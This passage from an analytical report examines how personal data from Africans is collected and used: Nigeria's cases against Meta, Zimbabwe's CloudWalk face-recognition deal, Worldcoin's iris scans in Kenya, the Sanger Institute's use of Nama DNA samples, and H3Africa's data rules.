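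The commission denies that it wrote off the fine. BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue* reported its spokesman as saying that it had reduced the sum, that Meta had paid part of it to the government, and that joint projects accounted for the rest. But the only payment Premium Times found in the agreement was for the commission's legal fees, and the commission has not disclosed the amount it says it received. The joint projects include a two-year programme of research, training for data-protection officers and public awareness, which the commission launched with Meta's support in June 2026, according to Techeconomy's *NDPC, Meta Launch Data Protection Initiative in Nigeria after $32.8m Settlement* (2026). The settlement replaced specific orders to Meta with general promises.

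### The courts in 2026

Private claimants have had mixed results. On 25 September 2026 Justice A.F. Pokanu of the Lagos High Court held that Meta had violated the constitutional privacy rights of six applicants (a rights organisation and five individuals) by profiling them for advertising. The judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity, and also found that Meta had transferred personal data abroad without authorisation, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). The court awarded the applicants $100,000 of the $200 million they had sought. Meta had until 20 November to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations comply with the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023, and it can appeal.

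Irish regulators, who supervise Meta for the EU, rejected the same contract argument in January 2023, more than three and a half years before the Lagos ruling. This is another sign that similar laws give different protection when enforcement speeds differ.

In the same month, a court in Imo State dismissed a $25 million privacy suit against Meta because the applicant had not produced enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo*). Individuals can rarely see what a company does with their data, so a regulator that can demand documents has a large advantage over them. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck down a separate penalty of 60 billion naira that the advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company, ruling that the regulator had exceeded its powers (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against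 Facebook Nigeria*).

### What a Nigerian user is worth to Meta

Meta does not publish its revenue from Nigeria, but its regional figures allow a rough estimate. Until the end of 2023, it reported revenue per Facebook user for four regions. In the last quarter of that year, the figure was $68.44 in the United States and Canada, $23.14 in Europe, $5.52 in Asia-Pacific and $4.50 in the "Rest of World", which combines Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

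At $4.50 a quarter, the average user in the region brings in $18 a year. This overstates 2023, because the last quarter is always the strongest, but Meta's worldwide revenue grew by about half over the next two years, so $18 is probably not too high for the region today. It is almost certainly too high for Nigeria, where income per person is roughly a tenth of Brazil's and advertisers have less reason to pay to reach users. The low case below assumes that a Nigerian user brings in a fifth of the regional average, which is a guess. Both cases use the NDPC's figure of 60 million people and treat all of them as active users.

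| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user per year | $3.60 | $18 |
| Revenue from 60 million users | $216 million | $1.08 billion |
| Share that depends on personal data | 4% | 52% |
| Revenue that depends on personal data | about $9 million | about $560 million |

The last two rows are there because only part of the revenue per user comes from personal data. A shoe shop would pay something to advertise on Facebook even if Meta knew nothing about the viewer. Estimates of how much personal data adds vary widely. Ravichandran and Korula (2019), two Google researchers, disabled tracking cookies for some visitors to large websites and found that the sites' advertising revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) studied a large media company and found that a cookie raised its revenue by about 4%. Neither study looked at Meta, which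 also knows what people do inside its own apps, so the true share could be above this range.

Meta's revenue from Nigerian users is more than its profit from them, because Meta has to pay for the engineers and data centres behind the service. Average revenue per user is also a poor guide to the value of any one person's data. If a single user in Ibadan deleted her account, Meta's predictions would hardly change. The value comes from having millions of records together, and because data isn't used up, Meta can use the same records for many purposes.

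The $220 million penalty equals about a year of Meta's Nigerian revenue under the low estimate and less than three months under the high one. This range does not show whether the fine would deter Meta, but if the high estimate is closer to the truth, the company's threat to leave Nigeria looks more like a bargaining move.

### Access and maps in return

Free Basics, the limited free internet service that Coleman criticised, was Facebook's most direct offer of something in return. Facebook launched it in Zambia in 2014 under the name Internet.org and brought it to Nigeria in 2016 with the mobile operator Airtel. Operators carried the traffic without charge, hoping users would later buy data. Websites had to meet Facebook's technical rules to take part. India's telecoms regulator in effect banned the service in 2016 by prohibiting operators from charging different prices for different content.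 *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) found that the service still kept spreading in Africa, reaching around thirty countries.

Studies of Free Basics found limited benefits. Romanosky and Chetty (2018) interviewed 35 users in South Africa and found that the service saved them money but steered them towards whatever was free. For *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), the citizen-media network Global Voices tested it in six countries, including Ghana and Kenya, and found no email service, little local content and poor coverage of local languages. Many of the sites offered came from American and British companies. Sen, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Walled Garden*, measured connections in Pakistan and South Africa and found network performance 4 to 12 times worse than on paid access to the same content. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that operators had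 been charging people for data on Facebook's supposedly free services, and that the charges had reached an estimated $7.8 million a month across all countries.

These findings show that Facebook and the operators decided which parts of the internet poor people could see. Users were not necessarily worse off than with no connection at all, and the South African interviews suggest that many were better off. Facebook said that it kept identifiable records for 90 days of which sites people used, so it could also learn things about its new users' interests that an ordinary website could not.

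Facebook's population maps offer Africans more in return. Its engineers ran image-recognition software over 11.5 billion small satellite images of Africa to find those that contained buildings. Researchers at Columbia University then spread census totals across those areas to estimate the population of squares about 30 metres wide. Facebook released the maps of most of the continent in 2019 for anyone to download. In Malawi, Red Cross volunteers had already used an early version to plan a measles and rubella campaign, and reached 100,000 homes in three days.

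The mapping project used no data from Facebook accounts, and nobody in Malawi lost anything when the company counted roofs from above. But the maps served Facebook's plans for extending internet access, and African governments did not choose the method or the purpose. Birhane objected that the company had appointed itself an authority on where Africans live. That objection is about control over knowledge, so making the maps free to download only partly addresses it. A ministry can check the maps against its own census, but it would need the images and computing power to make its own.

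### Breach, return and terms

On the first question, whether anyone breached individuals' rights, the evidence is much stronger for Nigeria than for the Lusaka scans. A regulator found breaches, a tribunal upheld its findings, and a Lagos judge reached a similar conclusion about Meta's advertising on separate evidence. Meta contests these conclusions, and its settlement with the NDPC contains no admission.

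Users benefit considerably from free messaging, which many small businesses depend on. A user who brings Meta between $4 and $18 a year may well value WhatsApp at more than that. However, any fine goes to the state, and the $100,000 award in Lagos covers only six applicants. Free Basics gave its users limited, slow internet access, while the maps went to governments and aid agencies as well as to Facebook.

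Meta set the terms in nearly every case. It wrote one policy for Europe and another for Nigeria, and it pressed Nigerians to accept theirs. Nigeria showed that an African state can challenge those terms before a tribunal and win. But only one dispute with a regulator has formally ended, and it left Meta with weaker obligations than the regulator first ordered and no promise of equal treatment.

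## Face images from Zimbabwe and iris scans from Kenya

Biometric data, such as face images, fingerprints and iris scans, can identify people by their bodies. People can't change their irises the way they can change a phone number, so data-protection laws usually set stricter rules for biometric data. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government made an agreement with a Chinese face-recognition company, which commentators have often described as handing over citizens' faces. In Kenya, about 300,000 people let a company from San Francisco and Berlin scan their irises in return for cryptocurrency.

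### Why a face-recognition company wants African faces

According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, face-recognition software finds the face in a picture, then rotates, scales and aligns it so that it can compare all faces in the same position. It then turns the face into a list of numbers. Developers train the software on several photographs each of many people, until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. If nearly all the photographs show East Asian people, the software becomes good at telling East Asian faces apart, but it may still give two Zimbabwean men almost the same numbers, and a police camera could then identify the wrong man.

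The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the best-known test of this kind of bias in 2018. They ran 1,270 pictures of lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries through software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, according to RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The software was guessing each person's gender, which is a different task from recognising them. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested recognition itself. Most algorithms produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, probably because of the mix of photographs in their training data.

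CloudWalk Technology, the Guangzhou start-up that made the agreement with Zimbabwe, gave a similar reason for wanting African data. According to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*, Yao Zhiqiang, a strategic director, said that black and Asian faces differ in bone structure and features as well as colour, and that the software needed enough data to learn the differences. CloudWalk had already adapted its product to darker skin using three-dimensional light technology. Zimbabwean photographs might have improved the product further, but the company could sell it without them.

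### What is known about the CloudWalk agreement

Zimbabwe and CloudWalk signed a framework agreement in March 2018. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, which relies on a report in The Zimbabwe Mail, CloudWalk was to provide face recognition for a financial-services network and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and to help set up a national face database. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* adds that Guangzhou's local government helped arrange the deal, and that the Zimbabweans had come to the city seeking a wider package that included infrastructure. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) reports that officials in Harare promoted the project as a way to keep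 law and order, with other public services to follow.

The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. The *Digest* (2018) of MISA Zimbabwe, a press-freedom organisation, called the details of Zimbabwe's agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the Chinese newspaper Global Times for this one. An early Global Times report, which Best Practice AI reproduces, covers the national database and quotes a CloudWalk employee on adjusting the system for darker skin. Building a database for a client does not necessarily give the supplier a copy to train on, and the claim that Zimbabwe gave its citizens' faces to China depends on the supplier having received one.

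Writers became more certain about this step as they repeated it. Quartz wrote in 2018 that Zimbabwe "may be giving away valuable data" from a database that Harare would share with CloudWalk. Foreign Policy reported that year that the deal was on hold until the election of 30 July, and described its effects only "if it goes through". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, presented the training of Chinese algorithms as China's gain from the deal. Techzim, a Zimbabwean technology site, used the present tense in its headline, *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*, although the article described a provision still to be carried out. In June 2022 Biometric Update's headline, *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, treated the transfer as complete, while the article said only that the company was "getting nearer" to a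 database of registered voters.

There is no good public evidence that any images reached CloudWalk. No delivery date, number of images or official confirmation appears to have come out since the signing. This does not prove that nothing was sent, because both sides had reasons to keep a security project quiet, but the project may also have stalled. The evidence does support the smaller claim that a Chinese company wanted images of African faces and Zimbabwe's government was willing to build a face database with its help.

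Zimbabweans would have had little legal protection if the transfer had gone ahead in 2018. The 2013 constitution guarantees a right to privacy, and a 2002 act set some rules for personal information held by public bodies, though the government was better known for using that act against journalists. Zimbabwe had no general data-protection law until December 2021. Someone who suspected that a photograph from the voter roll had been sent to Guangzhou would have had no specialist regulator to complain to, and would have had to prove a secret transfer in court.

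### The Orb and the 25 tokens

Far more is known about the scans in Kenya, because Tools for Humanity, the company that runs the Worldcoin project (now called World), had to explain itself to a regulator, a parliamentary committee and a court. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company with Alex Blania, who runs it. The company presents its technology as a way for people to prove online that they are human as AI gets better at mimicking them, according to Fortune (2025), which points out that OpenAI makes some of the tools that create the problem. Early on, the company also spoke of building the infrastructure for a universal basic income.

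The Orb is a metal sphere with cameras that photograph the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. It turns the image into a numeric code. In the standard method, software unrolls the ring into a flat strip, measures the pattern at many points and records the results as zeros and ones. Two scans of the same eye differ in a small share of the digits, because the lighting and the position of the eyelids vary, while scans of different eyes differ in about half. The system compares each new code with the stored ones, and if none is close, it accepts the person as new and issues a digital credential called World ID.

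TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data* (2026) reports that the Orb encodes and encrypts the image on the device and that the resulting codes are anonymous. But a code designed to recognise the same person again is not fully anonymous, even with no name attached. The project also used more than codes. The regulator's evidence in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) describes a form with a single consent for comparing codes, improving algorithms, training AI models on iris images and training staff. It allowed the company to send the data to the United States, India, Japan, Britain and Germany, among other countries. CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the data was stored on Amazon's cloud service in South Africa.

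People who signed up received 25 Worldcoin tokens, worth an estimated $45 to $54 (about 7,000 shillings). That was nearly half a month's minimum wage for a labourer in Nairobi. Agents earned a daily commission for recruiting people in shopping malls and at public events, according to an earlier ruling by the High Court of Kenya (2024). A government investigation found that some staff had installed the app for users, accepted the terms on their behalf and scanned them without properly explaining the purpose.

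The company told Parliament that 635,000 Kenyans had downloaded the app and 345,000 of them had not yet been scanned, according to Citizen Digital's *Worldcoin says 635K Kenyans have downloaded crypto app*. That leaves about 290,000 scanned. An official quoted by allAfrica said the company had announced more than 350,000 registrations, about a quarter of the data collected worldwide. Kenya had the most sign-ups of the 34 countries where the project operated.

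### From the first order to the High Court

The company began scanning Kenyans in 2021, in a trial it called the "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024) reports that the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner found out only in 2022, when BuzzFeed approached it for a story. On 23 June 2022 the regulator told the company to restrict its processing until 60 days had passed or the company had given a clear lawful basis. The company said in July that it had stopped the scans, and on 14 September it told the regulator that it would go ahead with processing.

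Justice Roselyne Aburili later called this message "utter defiance". That seems harsh, because the company sent it 83 days after the order, when the restriction had expired on the wording quoted in the judgment. The regulator also registered the company's German arm the next day. The company's later conduct is harder to defend. On 30 May 2023 the regulator ordered it to stop collecting the data immediately, with no time limit, but in July the company launched the full service in Nairobi.

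Large crowds queued at the city's main conference centre. On 2 August the government suspended the project, and a court order that month halted the data processing. The company said it wanted to work with local regulators, and JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) quotes it describing the service as "privacy-preserving". In September the regulator cancelled the company's registrations. Its determination held the company's American and German arms responsible for breaking the Data Protection Act, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023).

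The National Assembly set up a committee of 15 lawmakers to investigate. According to The Star (2023), Blania told them that Kenya's planned smart identity cards would hold more sensitive biometric data than World ID did, and proposed that the government adopt iris-based verification similar to his company's. The comparison is partly fair, but Kenyans can vote out a government that misuses its identity database. The committee found breaches of three acts, on data protection, consumer protection and cybercrime. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya* adds that the committee considered Worldcoin's aim of decentralising money a threat to statehood and recommended blocking Worldcoin's websites. Some of the lawmakers' concern was therefore about control of the currency and had little to do with privacy.

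Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, reports that prosecutors closed the police inquiry without charges, which appeared to clear the way for the project to return. But the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-rights organisation, and four other groups, including the Law Society of Kenya, had already taken the company to court.

Justice Aburili ruled largely in their favour on 5 May 2025. The company had argued that people took part voluntarily and with full information, that it had filed an impact assessment and that it had not paid anyone in ordinary currency. The judge found that the companies had breached the constitutional right to privacy, because they had no valid consent, no adequate assessment of the risks and no evidence that they had met the conditions for sending the data abroad. The judge gave them seven days to destroy the biometric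 data under the regulator's supervision. The ruling prohibited scanning without an adequate assessment or with consent obtained through an offer of Worldcoin, but it did not ban iris scanning as such. It awarded no damages to the people who had been scanned.

### Whether payment spoils consent

Kenyan law, like the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given. Justice Aburili concluded that the consent was not free because the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people, who might feel they had to agree to get them. The judge also described the scheme as luring "desperate and poor Kenyans".

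A serious objection to this reasoning is that an offer adds to someone's options, whereas a threat narrows them. A trader in Nairobi who walked past the Orb was no worse off than before it arrived. People take unpleasant jobs and join paid medical trials because they need the money, and the law does not usually treat their agreement as void. If payment alone invalidated consent, the company could have made its position safer by paying nothing, which would have left its users poorer. The free ultrasounds for volunteers in Lusaka were also an inducement, probably a strong one for women who could not otherwise get a scan.

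Payment is a better reason for doubt when it leads people to accept a risk they would otherwise take seriously. The danger from a leaked or misused iris scan may appear years later, while 7,000 shillings pays this month's rent. Someone with savings can wait and ask questions. In Lusaka, two ethics boards had weighed the risks before anyone was offered a scan, so the volunteers did not have to rely only on their own judgement. No independent body had approved the Worldcoin scans in this way, and the agents who explained them earned money from each sign-up.

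The judgment contains little evidence about how Kenyans decided whether to be scanned, and much of its reasoning is about what they "might" have felt. A survey of people in the queue could have shown whether they understood the scan and would have refused it for a smaller sum. The court did not need to settle this, because other defects were enough to invalidate the consent. One signature covered several purposes, so nobody could agree to the identity check and refuse the AI training. If an agent had accepted the terms for someone, that person had not consented at all.

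The ruling's focus on the tokens also leaves out price. If a well-informed Kenyan had agreed to sell an iris scan for $50 and the scan was worth far more to the company, the consent might be valid and the deal still unfair. Consent rules cannot fix that. The High Court declined to order the government to write guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, because the regulator said work on legislation was under way.

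### What deletion can undo

On 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, the regulator announced that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data it had collected from Kenyan citizens. The announcement followed a compliance audit (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). This is reasonably good evidence, because the regulator had opposed the company in court and had no obvious reason to protect it. But auditors can check the systems they are shown more easily than they can rule out copies elsewhere, and the data may have passed through several countries. The announcement also refers to "citizens", while the court's order covered everyone whose data the companies had collected in Kenya.

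Deletion protects people from a future leak and stops the company from using their scans for anything new, but it does not change models already trained on them. A model trained on Kenyan scans would keep any accuracy it gained from them. The consent form and the name of the trial phase make it likely that the company used Kenyan images for training, although the judgment does not establish which images went into which models.

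Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the remedy. A model that finds the edge of an iris probably reveals nothing about any particular Kenyan, so it poses little threat to their privacy. But the company keeps a benefit it obtained unlawfully. A court could order the company to retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or to destroy the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. Justice Aburili's order covered only the personal data.

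Nora Mbagathi, the director of the Katiba Institute, welcomed the deletion, saying that companies treat Africans as "an extractable data source". Deletion only partly addresses this complaint, because the company kept any product it had improved with the data. The people scanned kept their tokens, but Kenya has no share in the models or claim on future income from them.

The project no longer gives Africa much priority. The company told the Kenyan regulator that it was interested in returning under new rules. But in June 2026 it announced that it would concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and cut back in most other markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. It now plans to earn money from businesses that want to confirm their users are human. Mutung’u, Martin and Brewczyńska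 (2026), in *Regulatory entrepreneurship’s threat to digital sovereignty*, attribute the project's closure in Kenya to political and legal resistance, and treat the case as an example of African agencies using existing law to assert digital sovereignty.

### Rights, returns and terms

Nobody has established that Zimbabweans' face images were transferred, so it is impossible to say whether anyone breached their rights. In Kenya the regulator, the parliamentary committee and the High Court all found breaches. Kenya also acted quickly, suspending Worldcoin seven months before Spain's regulator ordered the project to stop there. Nigeria, by contrast, acted on Meta's privacy terms well after European regulators did.

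Zimbabwe's government stood to gain a surveillance system from CloudWalk, and the benefit to its citizens would have depended on how the police used it. Better accuracy on African faces would mean fewer mistaken arrests, but it would also help the police track opponents of the government. Kenyans received about $50 each and a digital identity with few uses at the time. The payment was more than Meta earns from a Nigerian user in a year on the estimates above, though the company that collected the iris scans paid in a token it had created.

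The two cases differ most in who agreed to the terms. Zimbabwe's government negotiated for people who had not been asked, and who could not have refused if their photographs were already in a state database. Kenyans could refuse to be scanned by the Orb, but they could not change the form, the price or the countries to which their data went. A government can in principle bargain for more than an individual can, including a share of the product or the right to inspect it, but Zimbabwe's is not known to have asked for either. Kenya's government intervened only after the scans had begun, when the remaining questions were whether they could continue and what would happen to the data.

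## African genomes in overseas laboratories

A person's genome, their full set of DNA, identifies them for life, as an iris does. It also carries information about their health, relatives and ancestry. Tools for Humanity could have trained its software on irises from almost anywhere, but geneticists have reasons to want African genomes in particular.

### Why African genomes are valuable

People have lived in Africa longer than anywhere else, and the groups that settled the other continents took only part of the existing genetic variation with them. African populations therefore have more variants, which are places in the DNA where people differ. They also tend to inherit DNA in shorter unbroken blocks, which makes it easier to tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect.

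By June 2021, about 86% of genomics research was on people of European descent and about 1% on Africans. Collecting more European genomes would not fill this gap, because some variants are very rare outside Africa. Researchers studying kidney function analysed the genomes of about 26,000 people in eastern, western and southern Africa and 81,000 people of African ancestry elsewhere (Wits University, 2026). Several of the variants they found were common in African populations but absent from European and Asian ones.

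Such variants can be worth a lot of money. In 2005 researchers in Texas found that about 2% of the African Americans in their study carried variants that disable a gene called PCSK9 and had unusually low levels of harmful cholesterol. The variants were very rare in white Americans. Drug companies developed medicines that imitate the effect, and the first two reached the market in 2015.

### From a blood sample to a file

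A nurse takes a few millilitres of blood, and a laboratory extracts the DNA from the white cells. A sequencing machine reads the DNA in millions of short fragments and writes them to a file. Software then matches each fragment to its place in a standard reference genome and lists the positions where the person's DNA differs from the reference, usually four to five million of them. The fragments take up roughly a hundred gigabytes, but the final list fits easily on a memory stick.

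A cheaper method uses a genotyping array, a chip that tests a person's DNA at selected positions, often about a million. The designers need to know beforehand which positions vary, so an array based on European genomes misses many African variants. Designing a good African array therefore requires African genomes, although the finished chip contains nobody's personal data.

A genome sequence is harder to control than the blood sample it came from. Sending a tube of blood abroad takes a courier and usually an export permit, and the blood runs out. Anyone with access to the sequence file can copy it in minutes, and a laboratory that sends back the tube may still have the sequence.

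### The dispute over the Sanger Institute

The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genetics laboratory near Cambridge in England, held DNA that African universities had collected from several indigenous groups. Stellenbosch University in South Africa had supplied samples from the Nama, a people of southern Africa. Law-in-Action's *A Way to Monetize African People*, which relies on the Daily Mail, reports that participants were told the samples would be used only to study "population history and human evolution".

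In October 2019 The Times of London published whistleblowers' allegations that the Sanger Institute had planned to use African DNA samples to make a commercial genotyping array for research on disease in Africa. Grens reports in *Sanger Institute Accused of Misusing African DNA Samples* that documents the newspaper reviewed indicated that the institute had discussed a sales deal with Thermo Fisher, an American maker of laboratory equipment, and had 75,000 arrays produced.

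Accounts of how the DNA reached the institute conflict, even among authors at Stellenbosch. Malherbe and Harriman, in *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, describe three moves:

1. Stellenbosch sent the samples to an American university with export permits and ethics clearance. The material transfer agreement, the contract for such shipments, barred the university from passing them on without Stellenbosch's written consent.
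2. The samples went to a second American university without that consent or a new agreement. Malherbe and Harriman blame the first university for failing to uphold the terms when a researcher left.
3. The second university sent them to the Sanger Institute, again without Stellenbosch's approval.

They add that South African law treats extracted DNA as human tissue and American law does not, which may partly explain the carelessness. But Singh and Moodley (2021), in *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*, wrote that the agreement allowed the transfer to the Sanger Institute for genome analysis, and that the dispute began when the institute allegedly shared the samples with a chip maker. If they are right, the institute received the samples properly and the problem was the later sharing. Outsiders cannot easily settle this without the transfer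 agreements.

Stellenbosch University wrote to the Sanger Institute in March 2019, telling it to stop any commercial activity and return the samples and data. In October, TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reported that the university's spokesman was still waiting for a full response and that neither the samples nor the data had come back. But Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, from the same week, quotes a senior university official as saying that the institute had promised in writing to stop any commercial activity, that all remaining samples had been returned as far as the university knew, and that the datasets were on their way. The University of KwaZulu-Natal opened its own investigation.

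The Sanger Institute denied any misuse. It said that an individual employee had made a "potential commercialisation proposal", which it did not pursue, and that it had sold no product from the research and would receive no revenue. This statement and the report of 75,000 arrays could both be true if the institute had the arrays made but never sold them.

The institute also cited two reviews that had cleared it. An independent barrister examined the issue in 2018, during an investigation of whistleblowers' complaints. Akst reports in *Wellcome Sanger Institute Leaders Accused of Bullying* that the investigation, which also covered accusations of sexism and mistreatment of staff, cleared the institute's director but found failings in how people had been managed. Later, intellectual-property lawyers whom the institute consulted concluded that it had not breached any contract or infringed anyone's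 intellectual property.

The lawyers' conclusion covers only part of the complaint. The Nama donors had consented to research and were not parties to the contracts between laboratories. If Malherbe and Harriman are right about the route, the institute may not have had a contract with Stellenbosch to breach. Whether it respected the donors' consent is a separate question, on which no court or regulator appears to have ruled. Kleinsmidt, in *Medicine and the Law*, assessed the case against the conditions in South Africa's data-protection act, including those on further use and cross-border transfer, but the act came fully into effect only in July 2020.

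After the whistleblowers came forward, the institute approached Stellenbosch to discuss benefit-sharing. The university refused because the donors had never consented to commercial use. It was right not to sign on their behalf, but it could have asked them whether they wanted to sell. Instead it told them it planned to demand the samples back and asked for their support. Insisting on the original consent protected the wishes the donors had first expressed, but it ended any chance of a share in the product.

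South African institutions were not well prepared for such a choice. During the same months as the dispute, Singh and Moodley interviewed 25 people who worked with stored samples or reviewed such research. At least six did not know of the different models of consent, and interviewees were generally unsure how to put benefit-sharing into practice.

### What H3Africa changed

Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) began in 2012, well before the dispute became public, in response to an older pattern in which foreign scientists took samples home and published the results with little African involvement. African scientists led the H3Africa projects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Wellcome, the British charity that also funds the Sanger Institute, paid for them. H3Africa puts their total investment at $176 million, for 51 projects in 30 African countries with 118,065 participants.

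H3Africa set up three biobanks, which store samples for later research, in Nigeria, Uganda and South Africa. *Building blocks for better biorepositories in Africa* (Croxton, Jonathan and colleagues, 2023) describes how these biobanks check consent and use transfer agreements. Under H3Africa's data policy (2020), a project has about two years to generate its data and two months to check them. The data then spend nine months in H3Africa's network, where the team can analyse them and other members can ask to collaborate. After that they go to the European Genome-phenome Archive, which outsiders can use with permission. For another 12 months, outsiders may analyse the data but not publish, unless the team publishes first. The African team therefore has a head start of up to 21 months on publishing once its data are ready.

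An independent committee, made up mostly of people at African institutions, decides who gets access. Applicants describe their research and sign an agreement not to sell the data, pass them on or try to identify participants. The committee checks that the proposed use fits the participants' consent, but does not judge the quality of the science. Companies can apply if the consent allows it.

These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong with the Nama samples, since one committee keeps the record of who has the data and why. However, the rules depend on users' honesty after the download. The committee can cut off a user's access and ask a journal to withdraw a paper, but it cannot retrieve a copied file. The archive is in Europe and is run partly from the same campus as the Sanger Institute.

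H3Africa's *DBAC Approvals*, the committee's public register, makes it possible to count who has used the data and samples.

| Period | Approved requests | From African institutions | Of these, in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 16 | 12 |

The African share of approvals rose from a third to 60%, though the numbers are small. The other four African approvals went to two Nigerian universities, one in Mauritius and one in Egypt, so most of the 30 participating countries do not appear in the register. The register understates African use because the teams that produced the data did not need to apply to use their own data. It also lists two American companies, one of which, Variant Bio, received a dozen datasets in 2025 for a study of immune variation in African groups.

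Evidence on training and equipment is stronger. Troyer (2023), in *Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa)*, an NIH review, counts more than 700 publications and 18 computing facilities. New or expanded bioinformatics programmes at African universities have produced more than 110 master's graduates and 20 PhDs. By 2023 H3Africa researchers had won 21 further NIH awards. Christian Happi, an H3Africa investigator, led the Nigerian centre that sequenced the first African genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. He also had other funders, so this work can be only partly credited to H3Africa.

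It is harder to say whether the programme changed authorship. *Building local capacity for genomics research in Africa* examined publications from 2004 to 2013 and found no significant rise in the share with an African first author. Almost 9% of the studies used data from sub-Saharan populations but had no first author at an African institution. The paper was meant as a baseline for judging H3Africa, but nobody appears to have published a matching count for the years since. More than 700 papers from African-led projects probably did raise the share of African first authors, but the size of the increase is a guess.

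The programme did not make African genomics financially independent. Its main funding has ended, and *The Value Proposition of Coordinated Population Cohorts Across Africa* says that many of its cohorts, the groups of people whom researchers follow over time, face an uncertain future. Many will collect no further data of this kind. H3Africa's *Enhancing Health Innovation Through Sustainable African Data and Biospecimen Oversight* (2025) proposes making the access committee continental. The Science for Africa Foundation, which is based in Nairobi and hosts the committee, has announced a further £10 million for African genomics, but this too comes from Wellcome. Nicky Mulder, a South African bioinformatician, set the goal in that announcement that "data from Africa remains in Africa". H3Africa did not achieve this, because it used a European archive.

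H3Africa did little to secure participants a share of commercial income. Its policy aims to keep the data and the conclusions drawn directly from them free of licence fees, and encourages patents on technology that could lead to health products. None of the 14 conditions in the access agreement requires a user to share income. If Variant Bio found a drug target in the data, it could patent the drug, and the agreement would not entitle participants to anything. This is defensible because fees might drive away researchers whose work would help African patients, and most genetic findings never earn any money. But the policy leaves participants relying on cheaper or better medicine, which may never reach them.

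The objection to the Sanger Institute's plan was that the donors had not agreed to commercial use and Stellenbosch had not approved it. Having an American company make a chip based on African DNA was not objectionable in itself, since Illumina, which is American, also makes the genotyping array that H3Africa designed for African genomes.

### The Nagoya Protocol and the Cali Fund

International law on benefit-sharing mainly covers plants, animals and microbes. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources. Under the convention's Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, countries can require a company or researcher to get permission before using a genetic resource and to agree on terms for sharing the benefits. The country where the company or researcher works is supposed to check that they have complied.

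The protocol works best when someone has to collect a physical sample. Suppose a company wants an enzyme from a bacterium in a Kenyan lake. If it sends a collector, Kenya can ask for a contract before the sample leaves. But if a university has already put the bacterium's sequence in a public database, the company can download it and synthesise the gene without negotiating with Kenya. Negotiators call such data digital sequence information. Many countries' laws do not cover it, and tracing a product back to one sequence among millions may be impossible.

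In 2024, at a UN conference in Cali, Colombia, governments agreed on a fund that doesn't require tracing genetic sequence data to its country of origin. Companies that use the data are asked to pay 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue if they exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company with $40 million in profit and $500 million in revenue would be asked for $400,000 or $500,000, respectively. At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

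Payment is voluntary, and the Cali Fund has received almost nothing since it opened in February 2025. Its *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records contributions of $1,000 by the end of that year. By October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026) reports that the money came from three companies. A single company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit would be expected to contribute $50,000, about seven times that total.

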